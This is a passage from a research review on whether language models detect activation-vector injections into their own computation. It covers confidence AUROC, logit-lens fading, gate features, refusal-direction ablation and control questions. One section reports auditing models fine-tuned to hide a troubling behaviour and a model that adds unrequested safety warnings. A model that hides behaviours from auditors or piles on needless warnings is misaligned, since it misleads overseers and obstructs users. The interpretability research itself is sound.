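and the ends of the interval convert to 0.26 and 0.84.

The d′ of 0.53 is only a conversion, because bell curves of equal width can't have produced the data. With averages 0.238 apart, that d′ would require a standard deviation of about 0.45 in both conditions, but numbers between 0 and 1 that average 0.858 can't have a standard deviation above 0.35.

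The alteration probably had a large effect on some trials and little or none on many others. If confidence were always 0.858 on shams, stayed there on 71% of altered trials, and fell to about 0.05 on the other 29%, the altered trials would average 0.62 and the AUROC would be 0.647. This pattern fits both the averages and the AUROC that Ferrara found. The real confidences surely vary more than this, but a steady drop of 0.24 on every altered trial would have produced a higher AUROC.

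Confidences near zero would also be ambiguous. Ferrara wanted to know how sure the model was of its answer, but "no change, confidence 0" may instead mean that the chance of a change is zero. If the model used the number this way more often on altered trials, confidence would still differ between the conditions, but the difference wouldn't show doubt about the "no".

### How strong the evidence is

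Ferrara calculated the AUROC for correctness for all eight models, and Qwen2.5-7B had the highest, at 0.647. The highest of eight estimates is more likely to be inflated by chance, and Ferrara did not correct for this. Based on the published interval, 0.647 is about 3.8 standard errors above chance, which gives a p-value near 0.0001. Multiplying by eight as a rough correction raises it to about 0.001, which is still small.

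GLM-4 9B had the second-highest estimate, 0.587, with a p-value of about 0.07 after the same correction. It reported a change on 6 of 90 altered trials and 4 of 88 shams, so predicting whether its answers were correct is slightly different from detecting the alteration. For detecting the alteration, its confidence has an AUROC of 0.571, with an interval that starts at 0.503. Ferrara treats this result only as consistent with the Qwen result. None of the other six models did better than chance.

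The published interval for Qwen2.5-7B may be too narrow. Ferrara computed it as if the 190 replies were independent, but they come from only 24 benchmark questions. Each question appears four times per condition, with two random seeds and two timings of the alteration. A sham changes nothing and the software always picks the most likely token, so the four sham replies to a question should be identical. In the worst case, four replies would give no more information than one, the standard error would double, and the interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.80. No result would then remain significant after the correction for eight models. The problem may be smaller than that because the altered replies can differ with the timing, and using the same questions in both conditions cancels some of the variation between questions. Resampling whole questions, as Ferrara did for the yes-or-no answers,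 would show how much this matters.

Rescoring the unreadable replies, which reversed the sign of the pooled yes-or-no result, only moved the AUROC from 0.647 to 0.653. This was an easy test for Qwen2.5-7B, though, since only 2 of its 192 replies were unreadable.

Ferrara found no link between confidence and the alteration in a smaller run used to check the procedure. The run had 24 pairs from six benchmark questions, and Qwen2.5-7B again said "no change" every time. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.36. A model that always gave a confidence of about 0.83 would get the same score. But an experiment with 24 pairs would usually fail to detect a true AUROC of 0.647, so the smaller run is only weak evidence against the later result.

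The larger set of trials could provide a much better test because it has 7,570 pairs from the same model, about 80 times as many as the smaller set. However, the paper's confidence results cover only the smaller set. The answers in the larger set also weren't perfectly constant, since an AUROC of 0.5005 over that many pairs implies about eight more "yes" answers on altered trials than on shams.

### Missing comparisons

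Ferrara compared confidence only between altered and sham trials. The study also included trials with a random vector, which disrupted Qwen2.5-7B's output almost exactly as much as the alteration did, but the paper doesn't report the model's confidence on them. The model may therefore have become less confident because of disruption in general.

The yes-or-no answers make this plausible. Qwen2.5-7B reported a change on about 4% of random-vector trials and none of the altered ones, GLM-4 9B on 38% and 7%, and Phi-4 on 58% and 30%. In seven of the eight models, the random vector produced more reports of a change than the alteration did, although for most of them Ferrara had matched the random vector to the alteration only in length. The particular thing that Ferrara altered doesn't seem to influence these answers.

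There were no control questions either, so we can't tell whether the model became less sure that its computation was unchanged or less sure of everything.

The paper also doesn't separate the confidence results by timing. If the whole effect came from trials where the alteration continued during the questions, the AUROC would be about 0.79 for that half of the trials and 0.5 for the other half. That would suggest the alteration interfered with how the model read the question or wrote the number. A similar drop in confidence in both halves would mean the effect outlasts the alteration, as the "cat" effect did in Vogel's experiment.

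The 0.647 result is for stated confidence. In an appendix, Ferrara distinguishes stated confidence from token probabilities and promises to report both, but the paper contains no results for token probabilities. So we don't know whether P(yes) rose on the altered trials, as it did for "cat", or whether only the written number changed.

The November follow-up did read probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B, but it asked the model to choose from eleven lettered descriptions of what had changed. Ferrara measured how far each option's probability moved when the injected vector was present, compared with a model that saw only the text. At the highest strength, the matching option moved the most in 15% to 55% of tasks with vectors for joy, calm, the ocean and music, compared with one in eleven by chance. The vectors for pain and sadness showed no such effect. The share of trials in which the model's top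 answer was the injected concept changed by at most 9 percentage points, so its top answer hardly became more accurate.

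## The view that the model detects the change but does not say so

Ferrara's results don't explain why Qwen2.5-7B became less confident. The network may detect the change while other processing keeps the answer at "no". vgel and colleagues describe a model as many circuits that share the same weights. Some lower the probability of any claim to introspect, perhaps because of skeptical text in the training data, and others raise it whether or not the claim is true. Neither kind can make P(yes) higher with an injection than without one, so some other part of the network must respond to the injection and push toward the right answer, even when the rest outweighs it.

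That argument shows only that the injection leaves a trace that reaches the answer, but researchers can also test the view itself. If the view is right, the signal should be stronger somewhere inside the network than at the output. And if something holds the answer at "no", weakening it should make the model right more often, as well as more likely to say "yes".

### The experiment

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues extended the "cat" experiment to nine concepts, with ten versions of each vector. They used the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the same procedure. They injected the vector only while the model processed the opening message and dummy reply, then removed it, asked the question and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

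The opening message tells the model that half of all trials contain an injection and then, even on sham trials, that a concept "has been injected into this message". Someone who read only this text would think an injection quite likely, but the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2%, so its "no" looks more like a default than a conclusion from the prompt.

In a second version, the first message included a document that says language models can introspect, explains how stored results carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The logit differences in the table are calculated from the published averages, assuming that "yes" and "no" are the only answers.

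| Prompt | P(yes) without injection | P(yes) with injection | Logit difference without | Logit difference with | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.2% | 0.3% | −6.21 | −5.81 | 0.4 |
| With the document | 0.8% | 39.9% | −4.82 | −0.41 | 4.4 |

The 0.4 is imprecise because the probabilities are rounded to a tenth of a per cent, so the true value could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.85. The 4.4 is much more reliable, and vgel and colleagues report the same figure. The average P(yes) stays below 50% even with the document, but it varies between concepts, and "yes" became the most likely answer in some cases.

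A fixed reluctance to say "yes" can't explain these numbers. On sham trials, the document raises the logit difference from −6.21 to −4.82. If the injection always added 0.4, the logit difference with both would be −4.42, giving a P(yes) of about 1.2%, far below the observed 39.9%. So the document didn't only make the model more willing to say "yes". It also made the injection's effect about ten times as large. Perhaps the model detected the injection under both prompts, and the document increased how much that detection affected the answer. Or perhaps the network did very little with the trace until the document made it relevant. Only the first would mean the model detected something without saying so, and we can't determine which is right from the output alone.

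### Twenty-four prompts

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried every combination of four descriptions of the alteration and six choices of document, one of which was no document at all. One description was accurate. Another falsely said that they had fine-tuned the model's weights. A vague one didn't say what they had done and asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", and a poetic one asked whether anything was "echoing". They scored each combination by its balanced accuracy,

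½ [P(yes | injection) + P(no | no injection)],

which is 50% plus half the rise in P(yes).

With the accurate description, balanced accuracy was 50.1% without a document and about 70% with the document on introspection. No other document raised it above 57%. One of these was a cheerful text about balcony gardening that, like the introspection document, opens by telling the reader that something is possible even though they may have heard otherwise. Another covered the history of introspection in human psychology. Neither encouragement nor the topic of introspection seems to be enough to produce the larger improvement, at least for this model.

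The false description did no worse. It reached 84% with the document on introspection and at most 61% with any other document. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the model can't determine what kind of alteration they made.

The vague question scored 68% without any document and between 72% and 84% with one, doing best with meaningless Latin filler. But this question is the easiest to answer without detecting an alteration. If "love" is still active in the stored results, a concept is salient, and "yes" is correct whether or not anyone put it there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this. The 84% for the false description is better evidence for their view, because that question is about an alteration.

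With some prompts, the answer still depended on the injection, but in the wrong direction. When the prompt included the accurate description and a poetic text about attention, P(yes) was 47% on sham trials and lower on trials with an injection.

### Two larger models

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with three versions of each vector on two models with 80 layers. These are the results for the accurate description:

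| Model | Accuracy without a document | Accuracy with the document on introspection | Change in P(yes) from injection, with the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% | +39 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% | −24 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | about 55% | 88.6% | +77 points |

In Llama-3.3-70B, the injection raised P(yes) by about 50 points even with the plain prompt. With the document added, the model answered "yes" on 97% of sham trials and about 73% of injection trials. Telling a model that introspection is possible can therefore produce false reports as well as correct ones. In Qwen2.5-72B, almost any document helped, and the best result, 96.6%, came from the false description with the poetic text.

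These results support the claim that models can respond correctly to earlier injections, but not any single account of what stops them from doing so. If a learned habit of denying introspection were the main obstacle in every model, the same document should have helped all three.

### A signal that fades in the last layers

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to see where in the network the signal appears. They added up the probabilities of several spellings of "yes" and its Chinese equivalent, because the middle layers don't always favour the form that appears in the output.

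The injection ends at layer 42, but P(yes) doesn't differ between injected and sham trials until about layer 48. The gap is widest around layers 58 to 62, where P(yes) on injected trials approaches 100% under the best prompts. The gap then shrinks sharply in the last two or three layers. The same pattern appears across prompts, and both larger models also show a drop near the end. We would expect this if the network computed a correct answer and later layers suppressed it.

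But the gap in P(yes) could shrink even if the last layers didn't remove the signal. Suppose the logit difference at layer 60 is 3.0 with an injection and −1.4 without, so that P(yes) is 95% and 20%. If the last layers subtract 3.4 from both, the probabilities become 40% and 0.8%. The gap falls from 75 points to 39, although the two conditions are as far apart in logits as before. In that case, the last layers would only have raised the model's threshold for saying "yes". That can't be the whole explanation, because information about which concept the researchers injected also drops in the last two layers, and a general push toward "no" wouldn't cause that.

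Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They followed Lindsey's procedure, in which the vector stays active during the reply. They examined only the injected trials on which the model coherently denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of P(yes) to P(no) was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, a rise of 2.3 to 6.9 in the logit difference. The late layers then lowered the ratio. When they asked unrelated questions whose answer was "no", the injection lowered the ratio instead of raising it.

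This is more direct evidence for the view than the averages from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, because it comes only from trials where the model said "no". But it still depends on the logit lens. To find out whether the late layers suppress a correct answer, researchers have to change parts of the network and see whether the answer changes.

### What may hold the answer at "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B, a 62-layer open model from Google. They asked Lindsey's question and had another language model grade the replies. Gemma reported an injection on an average of 38% of injected trials and never on a sham trial. It reported an injection at least 90% of the time for 55 concepts and never for 63 others. The absence of false reports also depends on details of the prompt. Macar and colleagues numbered their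 trials from 1 to 10 because some higher numbers cause false reports. For example, "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples.

Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part called an MLP, which processes one token at a time. Removing the effect of the injection from the MLP at layer 45 reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, more than for any other layer. To look inside the MLPs, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, separately trained networks that approximate an MLP with a large number of features, each of which is active on only some inputs. They scored every feature by how much it moves the yes–no logit difference directly:

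score = a × d · (u(yes) − u(no)),

where a is how active the feature is, d is the direction it adds to the activations, and u(yes) and u(no) are the rows of the final matrix for the two words.

Macar and colleagues call the 200 features with the most negative scores, which push hardest toward "no", gates. Many are most active without an injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger. Outside this experiment, they tend to be active just before or within negative answers to questions. When Macar and colleagues set the gates on injected trials to their values from sham trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected trials into sham trials made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

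The features that suppress the gates, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, lie mostly in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each becomes more active as an injection in its preferred direction gets stronger. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is "granite", and others to interjections of surprise. Removing all the carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity, but removing a small number had little effect on detection.

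The model seems to report an injection when many weak pieces of evidence together turn off a default "no". Macar and colleagues found that resetting the 200 features that push hardest toward "yes" made no difference. An injection may therefore change the probability without changing the answer if it weakens the gates behind the default "no" but doesn't turn them off. The main gate was less suppressed for concepts that Gemma rarely reported, but the correlation between its activity and the detection rate was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in detection rate between concepts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider this mechanism a plausible match for the fading in their own model, but they haven't tested it.

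Zou and colleagues found a similar division in attention heads, in their task of finding the altered word among ten. In each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, they found 32 heads in the middle layers that influenced whether the model named a word, and one or two heads in a later layer that influenced which word it named. When they reset the 32 heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often, even when they supplied the later heads with the correct location. In those cases the network contained the information needed for a correct answer but did not report it.

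Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that no single head or attention layer mattered much. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement, since naming the altered word requires the model to move information between tokens. Zou and colleagues also selected their heads as a group, which can reveal an effect that no head has alone. Their results don't rely on transcoders or on a second model's grading, so they independently support the idea of a gate.

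### Refusal and preference training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the same training may teach them to deny having thoughts. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations, which researchers find by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Macar and colleagues removed this direction from every layer with

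h′ = h − w (h · r / |r|²) r,

where h is the activation, r is the refusal direction and w sets how much of it to remove. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They used a weaker injection here than in their other experiments, because the modified model became incoherent at higher strengths.

We can use d′ to ask whether the model got better at telling the conditions apart or only became readier to say "yes". After the change,

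d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) = 0.35 + 1.45 ≈ 1.81.

If the original model's d′ was already 1.81, a detection rate of 10.8% would imply a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, which many experiments would record as 0%. The whole improvement could then come from a lower threshold. That would support the view, because the original model would already have distinguished the two conditions but had too high a threshold for reporting the difference.

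Macar and colleagues repeated the test on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, this time using the yes–no logit difference to estimate detection. At the best layer and strength, removing the refusal direction increased the gap between detection and false positives by 15 to 58 percentage points. Removing a random direction generally didn't help. Fine-tuning the models on examples that affirm having thoughts also raised detection.

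But refusal can't be the only reason the answer stays "no". The gates in Gemma still worked normally after Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction. The direction along which easily detected concepts differ from the others is also nearly at right angles to the refusal direction.

If chat training merely hid an existing ability, a base model, which has had no training as a chat assistant, should show it openly. But Gemma's base version reported an injection on 39.5% to 41.7% of injected trials and on 42.3% of sham trials. Sampled answers are quite sensitive to changes in the logit difference when the rates are near 50%. A rise of 0.4, the average effect of injection on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the plain prompt, would have raised the rate from 42.3% to about 52%. The grader counted incoherent replies as "no", which may have concealed a small signal, but there is no sign of a strong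 one.

Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good replies, the model reported injections 11.5 points less often on injected trials than on sham trials. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two replies, it reported them 9.8 points more often on injected trials than on sham trials, with almost no false positives.

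They also ran the preference training themselves on 5,000 pairs of replies. With the normal pairs, the difference was +14.4 points. Marking the better reply at random in each pair reduced it to +0.6, and always marking the worse reply as better gave −21.8. Training only on the better replies didn't work either. The subject of the pairs mattered less. Pairs about mathematics alone gave +7.8, pairs in various languages gave +14.9, and safety pairs gave the smallest benefit, +3.8.

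Preference training seems to have produced the default "no" and accurate reports together, which goes against the idea that safety training took away an ability the model already had. A base model that says "yes" on 42% of sham trials isn't giving useful reports. A later "yes" is informative because the model says "no" by default, but the same default hides injections too weak to overcome it.

### Training models to report changes

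Several groups have trained models to make these reports, as Ferrara did with Qwen2.5-7B. The largest such experiment, *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025), fine-tuned seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 500 injected concepts and tested them on 121 others. Before training, the models reported between 0% and 8.1% of injections. After training, they reported between 43.3% and 95.5%, with no false positives on sham trials. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, also named the right concept 71.2% of the time.

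High scores after training don't show that the model could detect injections beforehand. Rivera and Africa trained it on over 13,000 examples, half of them ordinary instructions, and adjusted weights throughout the network, which is enough to create a new detector. The trained model detected at least 64% of vectors from methods that gave nearly the same directions as the training vectors, but at most 9% from methods that gave quite different directions. It never reported a random vector in that comparison. A model that already had a general ability to detect disturbances should have done better.

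Rivera and Africa argue that training redirected something the network was already doing. In both the original and the trained version of Gemma 2 9B, a simple linear formula predicts fairly well how an injected vector changes the activations at the last layer. But adding the change predicted for the original model to the trained one didn't cause a report. So the original model carries the vector forward predictably without linking it to the answer "yes". This is a trace of the vector, like the ones Ferrara's probes found, and not a detection that something suppresses.

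Training also made the models worse in some ways. Gemma 2 9B's score on a school mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Models trained to detect injections were 4 to 25 percentage points more likely to be pushed into wrong answers by an injected vector, so being able to report an alteration didn't help them resist it.

A much smaller change to the network gives stronger evidence about the untrained model. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it at one layer of Gemma on every trial. Because the vector is the same on injected and sham trials, it can't carry information about which is which. Yet on 100 concepts not used in training, it raised detection by 75 percentage points without adding any false positives. The original network must therefore do most of the computation that distinguishes the two kinds of trial. But the vector might start a process that the model doesn't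 normally use, as the document on introspection might.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, make a similar argument about habits learned in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known habits, such as making mistakes when asked to fix spelling. They then trained an adapter, a single small set of added weights that makes any copy describe its own habit. The adapter also worked on models outside the training set. In a benchmark of 56 models trained to hide a troubling behaviour, an auditing system with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. On Qwen3-14B, even adding one constant vector at a single layer made correct descriptions 2.4 times as frequent as with no adapter.

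Shenoy and colleagues also applied the logit lens to a model with a habit of adding safety warnings to every sentence. When asked about its habits without the adapter, the model didn't describe this one, but words about hazards and protective gear appeared in its middle layers and faded before the final layer. With the adapter, they lasted to the final layer. This resembles the fading in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, but it is a single example, and the words might appear only because the model is about to write a warning. Shenoy and colleagues also report many false positives, in which the adapter makes models say they have habits that they don't have but that were in the adapter's training set. They don't claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

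### What the model would be detecting

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues define "introspection" as a report that depends on an internal state and that nobody could make from the text alone. They prefer a simple explanation of their experiment, in which the injected concept remains in the stored results and later layers use it to answer the question. They say that none of their findings requires a separate process that represents the network's own state as unusual.

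Vgel and colleagues suggest three reasons why the signal fades in the last layers, but they did not test any of them. Training on human feedback may penalize claims to unusual abilities. The text used in earlier training may make such claims look unlikely. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no". Macar and colleagues' results favour the first explanation, but only for the models they studied. Vgel and colleagues also say they chose their nine concepts partly because detection worked well for them, so the concepts aren't a random sample.

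Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also didn't test whether the model can distinguish an injected concept from one that entered through the text. If it can't, it may be detecting only that a concept is unusually active.

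## The view that the shift is a side effect of disturbing the model

An injection can raise P(yes) even if the model doesn't detect it. The added vector changes the input to every later layer, and this disturbance may make "no" less likely on any question. In that case, a shift on the detection question wouldn't be evidence of self-knowledge, because P(yes) would also rise on unrelated questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" Several researchers have compared the shifts on detection questions and unrelated questions, and in some models they found almost no difference.

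### The same shift on unrelated questions

Hahami and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B that they might inject a thought into a sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", then asked whether it had detected one. They tried ten concept vectors at eight layers and five strengths. Without an injection, the yes–no logit difference was −3.96. The strongest injection at layer 0 raised it by 3.19, to −0.77, so the model still favored "no" on average. But when they scored trials by comparing the logit difference with its normal value, the model appeared to detect these injections with 97.3% accuracy.

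They then repeated the injections and asked factual questions whose answer is "no". In the same setting, the logit difference rose by 3.22. The table shows the average shifts over all five strengths at some layers.

| Layer of injection | Shift on the detection question | Shift on the factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
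| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

Over the 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average, so nobody could tell from the size of a shift whether the question was about an injected thought or about breathing underwater. The same model could often identify which of several sentences contained the injection, so the vector did leave usable information, but the model didn't use it to answer the yes-or-no question.

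Victor Godet, in *Introspection or confusion?*, saw a similar pattern in a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model, using a vector for text in capital letters. As the vector got stronger, the logit difference rose both for the detection question and for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" At one intermediate strength, the model said it detected a thought but still denied that 1+1=3, so counting only its answers would have made the effect look specific to detection. Lindsey's control questions for Claude had this weakness, because Lindsey reported how often the model said "yes" and not how far its logits moved.

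*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports almost the same numbers for Llama 3.1 8B but draws the opposite conclusion. It compares the detection question with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" at three layers and four strengths, and again finds a correlation of 0.999. It reports an average signal of −0.006 on the control question and concludes that the model is sensitive to the injection and has no general bias toward "yes". But it defines the signal as the yes–no logit difference, so a value near zero would mean that the model gave "yes" and "no" about equal probability when asked whether it believed that 1+1=3. The number is more plausibly the gap between the two questions, which is −0.01 in Hahami and colleagues' results. If so, the signals on the two questions moved together, which is evidence for a general bias.

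### Fourteen models

Agastya Sridharan's *Introspection or entropy?* compares the two shifts in 14 open models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven depths in the network and five strengths. Each model's score was its shift on the detection question minus its shift on factual questions whose answer is "no". The average score was +0.013 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to 0.163.

That average combines large effects in opposite directions. The detection question moved much more than the factual questions in Qwen-1.7B (+4.14) and Llama-3B (+3.27), and much less in OLMo-7B (−2.79) and Qwen-32B (−2.83). The interval is also too narrow for a claim about models in general. If we count each model as one observation, the spread of these four scores alone makes the interval extend at least one logit on either side of the average. So the near-zero average shows that the detection question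 has no consistent advantage, but it doesn't show that a typical model treats the two kinds of question alike.

The shifts on the two kinds of question often rose and fell together as Sridharan changed the concept, layer and strength. The correlation was almost perfect in Llama 3.1 8B but weaker in Qwen-1.7B, Qwen-32B, Qwen-235B and OLMo-7B, so the Llama result is not typical.

### The pull toward uncertainty

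Sridharan found that a question's starting point predicted its shift. Questions with a very negative logit difference moved a long way toward "yes", and those near zero moved little. This suggests that injection shrinks the logit difference, whatever the question is about. If L is the normal difference and k is the fraction that the injection removes, the new difference is

L′ = (1 − k) L.

With k = 0.5, a difference of −6 becomes −3, which raises P(yes) from 0.25% to 4.7%. A difference of +6 becomes +3, which lowers P(yes) from 99.75% to 95.3%. In both cases the model gives the same answer with less confidence. A pull of this kind can't change which answer is more likely, because shrinking a number doesn't change its sign.

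The pull can also create a difference between two questions when the model has detected nothing. If the detection question starts at −6 and a factual question at −2, halving both raises them by 3 and 1, which gives the detection question an apparent advantage of 2 logits. The reverse seems to have happened in Qwen-32B. Its detection question started at −2.4 and rose by 0.72, while its factual questions started at −8.9 and rose by 3.55, or 40% of the way to zero. If the detection question had also risen 40% of the way, it would have risen by 0.96, so the pull accounts for all but 0.24 of the 2.83-logit difference between the two rises.

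Sridharan suggests several causes for the pull, such as activations moving outside the range that later layers can process, but did not test any of them. The rescaling before the final layer's output could be enough. The network divides the running total of activations by its overall size before computing the logits. Suppose the vector v is at right angles to the running total h and favours neither "yes" nor "no". It makes the total longer without adding anything to either answer, so the rescaling multiplies the logit difference by

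|h| / √(|h|² + |v|²).

The difference halves when v is about 1.7 times as long as h, but only if v is still in the running total when the model answers.

### Reversed questions

A general push toward "yes" and a pull toward uncertainty both make "yes" more likely on a question whose normal answer is "no". To tell the two apart, Sridharan reversed the questions. "Is the Earth flat?" became "Is the Earth round?", and the detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" A push toward "yes" should make the model more sure that the Earth is round, whereas a pull toward uncertainty should make it less sure.

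The results were mixed across models. Injection moved answers to the reversed factual questions strongly toward "no" in Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B, as expected from the pull. In Qwen-235B, it moved answers to both the reversed factual questions and the reversed detection question toward "no". Viewed alone, the change on the detection question would have looked like successful detection. In Gemma-1B and Mistral-123B, however, answers to the factual questions moved toward "yes". Qwen-14B moved strongly toward saying that nothing had been injected when something had.

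Sridharan found a clearer pattern after plotting every question by its starting value. Large differences of either sign shrank toward zero. But this didn't happen in every experiment. When Hahami and colleagues injected at layer 8 or later, the detection question moved from −3.96 further toward "no". A reader who repeated Godet's test on two Gemma 2 models also found that the result depended on the concept. For "sandwich", the detection question separated from the control question as the vector got stronger, while for "water" the two were much closer.

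### What this predicts for Qwen2.5-7B

The pull would also explain why Qwen2.5-7B always answered "no" in Ferrara's experiment but was less confident when altered. Its average confidence in "no" fell from 0.858 to 0.620. If we treat these averages as probabilities, that is a drop from 1.80 to 0.49 in logits, or 73%. This comparison is rough because the model wrote its confidence as text and the calculation uses averages. But a model that became less certain about everything would produce this kind of result without detecting the alteration.

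To find out, someone could repeat the experiment with four kinds of question and record the yes–no logit difference for each. The three explanations predict different patterns:

| Question | General push toward "yes" | Pull toward uncertainty | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has your computation changed? | toward "yes" | toward "yes" | toward "yes" |
| Is your computation unchanged? | toward "yes" | toward "no" | toward "no" |
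| Is the Earth flat? | toward "yes" | toward "yes" | no change |
| Is the Earth round? | toward "yes" | toward "no" | no change |

The pull and detection make the same predictions for both questions about the model, so only the unrelated questions can separate them. Those questions should start at about the same distance from zero as the detection question. If that isn't possible, the researcher can use many unrelated questions with different starting values and fit

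shift = b − kL + d,

where b is the push toward "yes", k is the pull, and d is an extra term for the detection question only. If d is close to zero, the question about the model's own state moved no more than any other question with the same starting value would have.

### Vogel's reply on timing

In a comment on Sridharan's post, Vogel objected that Sridharan's experiment differed from her team's. Sridharan's software left the vector active while the model read and answered the question, whereas Vogel's team had removed it before asking. Vogel argued that an active vector adds a lot of noise unrelated to the concept, and that this noise probably caused the uncertainty Sridharan saw.

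This is a reasonable objection to applying Sridharan's results to her experiment. The rescaling explanation, for example, doesn't work if the vector is no longer present. But removing the vector isn't enough to make the shift specific to detection. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector only into the sentence before the question, and the shift was still the same size on detection and factual questions.

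Lederman and Mahowald tested part of Vogel's objection on Qwen3-235B. They compared injections that continued through the reply with injections that stopped at the end of the question. Stopping early barely changed how often the model reported a thought. When the injection was in the later layers, though, stopping early made the model name the right concept much less often. So the reports didn't depend on disturbing the model while it wrote. But the vector was still active while the model read the question, so the test doesn't fully reproduce the timing in Vogel's experiment.

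### Why probabilities can hide a shift

Vogel's team also asked control questions, but reported the results mainly as probabilities. A small shift ΔL in the logit difference changes the probability by about

ΔP ≈ P(1 − P) ΔL.

The same logit shift therefore changes the probability about 250 times as much at 50% as at 0.1% or 99.9%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used four groups of control questions. For the prompts that accurately described the injection, the largest changes in P(yes) were:

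| Questions | Example | Largest change in P(yes) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 with a certain answer | Is 2 + 2 equal to 4? | under 0.2 points |
| 6 with no clear answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| 4 that confuse the model | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |
| Detection question | Do you detect an injected thought? | 39.1 points |

The questions the model is certain about are weak evidence against a general push. They start so close to 0% or 100% that even a large logit shift barely changes the probability. A question that starts at 0.001% must rise by 5.3 logits for P(yes) to increase by 0.2 points, and the detection question rose by only 4.4 logits in the prompt with the document on introspection. In the plain prompt, the detection question went from 0.2% to 0.3%, so by the 0.2-point standard it didn't move either. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues plot the logit shifts in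 an appendix but don't discuss them.

In several prompts, the confusing questions moved more than the detection question, which could be evidence that the shift is a side effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that injection may interact with uncertainty, but here the comparison in logits favours them. A 25.8-point rise on the confusing questions is only about 1.1 to 1.6 logits if they started anywhere between 10% and 60%. The 39.1-point rise on the detection question, which started at 0.8%, is much larger in logits.

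### Whether a pull can explain Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results

These results don't fit a pull toward uncertainty that affects every question equally. In the plain prompt, the injection removed about 6% of the detection question's logit difference, or at most 14% given the rounding. With the document on introspection, the same vectors at the same strength removed 91%. A pull that strong on every question would have been obvious even in probabilities. The probability of a "yes" with a logit difference of +6 would have fallen from 99.75% to about 62%, but probabilities on the questions with near-certain answers moved by less than 0.2 percentage points.

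With other prompts, P(yes) rose past 50%, which a pull toward uncertainty can't cause. When the prompt included the document on introspection, an injection raised Qwen2.5-72B's P(yes) by 77 points, so it must have reached at least 77%. With the same document and the false description, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's P(yes) must have reached at least 68%. A pull toward uncertainty also can't explain Fornasiere and colleagues' experiment, in which strong random noise made most of the models say "yes" nearly every time.

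In Llama-3.3-70B, on the other hand, the injection raised P(yes) with the plain prompt, where the model normally leaned towards "no", and lowered it with the document on introspection, where the model normally said "yes". A model that detected injections should have become more likely to say "yes" in both cases. A disturbance that weakens whichever answer the prompt favours would produce both changes, although the vector was inactive when the model answered.

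### Random vectors

If any disturbance is enough to cause the shift, a random vector should work as well as a concept vector. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same length at every layer. Over 16 prompts, the noise raised P(yes) by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. The largest effect of noise was 10.9 points, in a prompt with the vague question and the poetic document, where concept vectors raised P(yes) by 45.1 points. The logit scale matters less here because the starting probability is the same for both kinds of vector.

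Zou and colleagues got a similar result when they asked models to name the altered word. Across 180,000 injected trials for each of three models, random vectors of the same length didn't make the models report an alteration more often than when nothing was injected. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the injected concept, not just to a disturbance.

These results rule out the vector's length alone as the cause of the shift. But neither experiment used the stricter control that Ferrara proposes, which matches vectors by their effect on the output, so the concept vectors may have worked better only because they disturbed the output more. Godet also got similar shifts from random vectors in small models, and in Ferrara's experiment random vectors usually produced more reports of a change than the actual alteration did.

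### Questions that resemble the detection question

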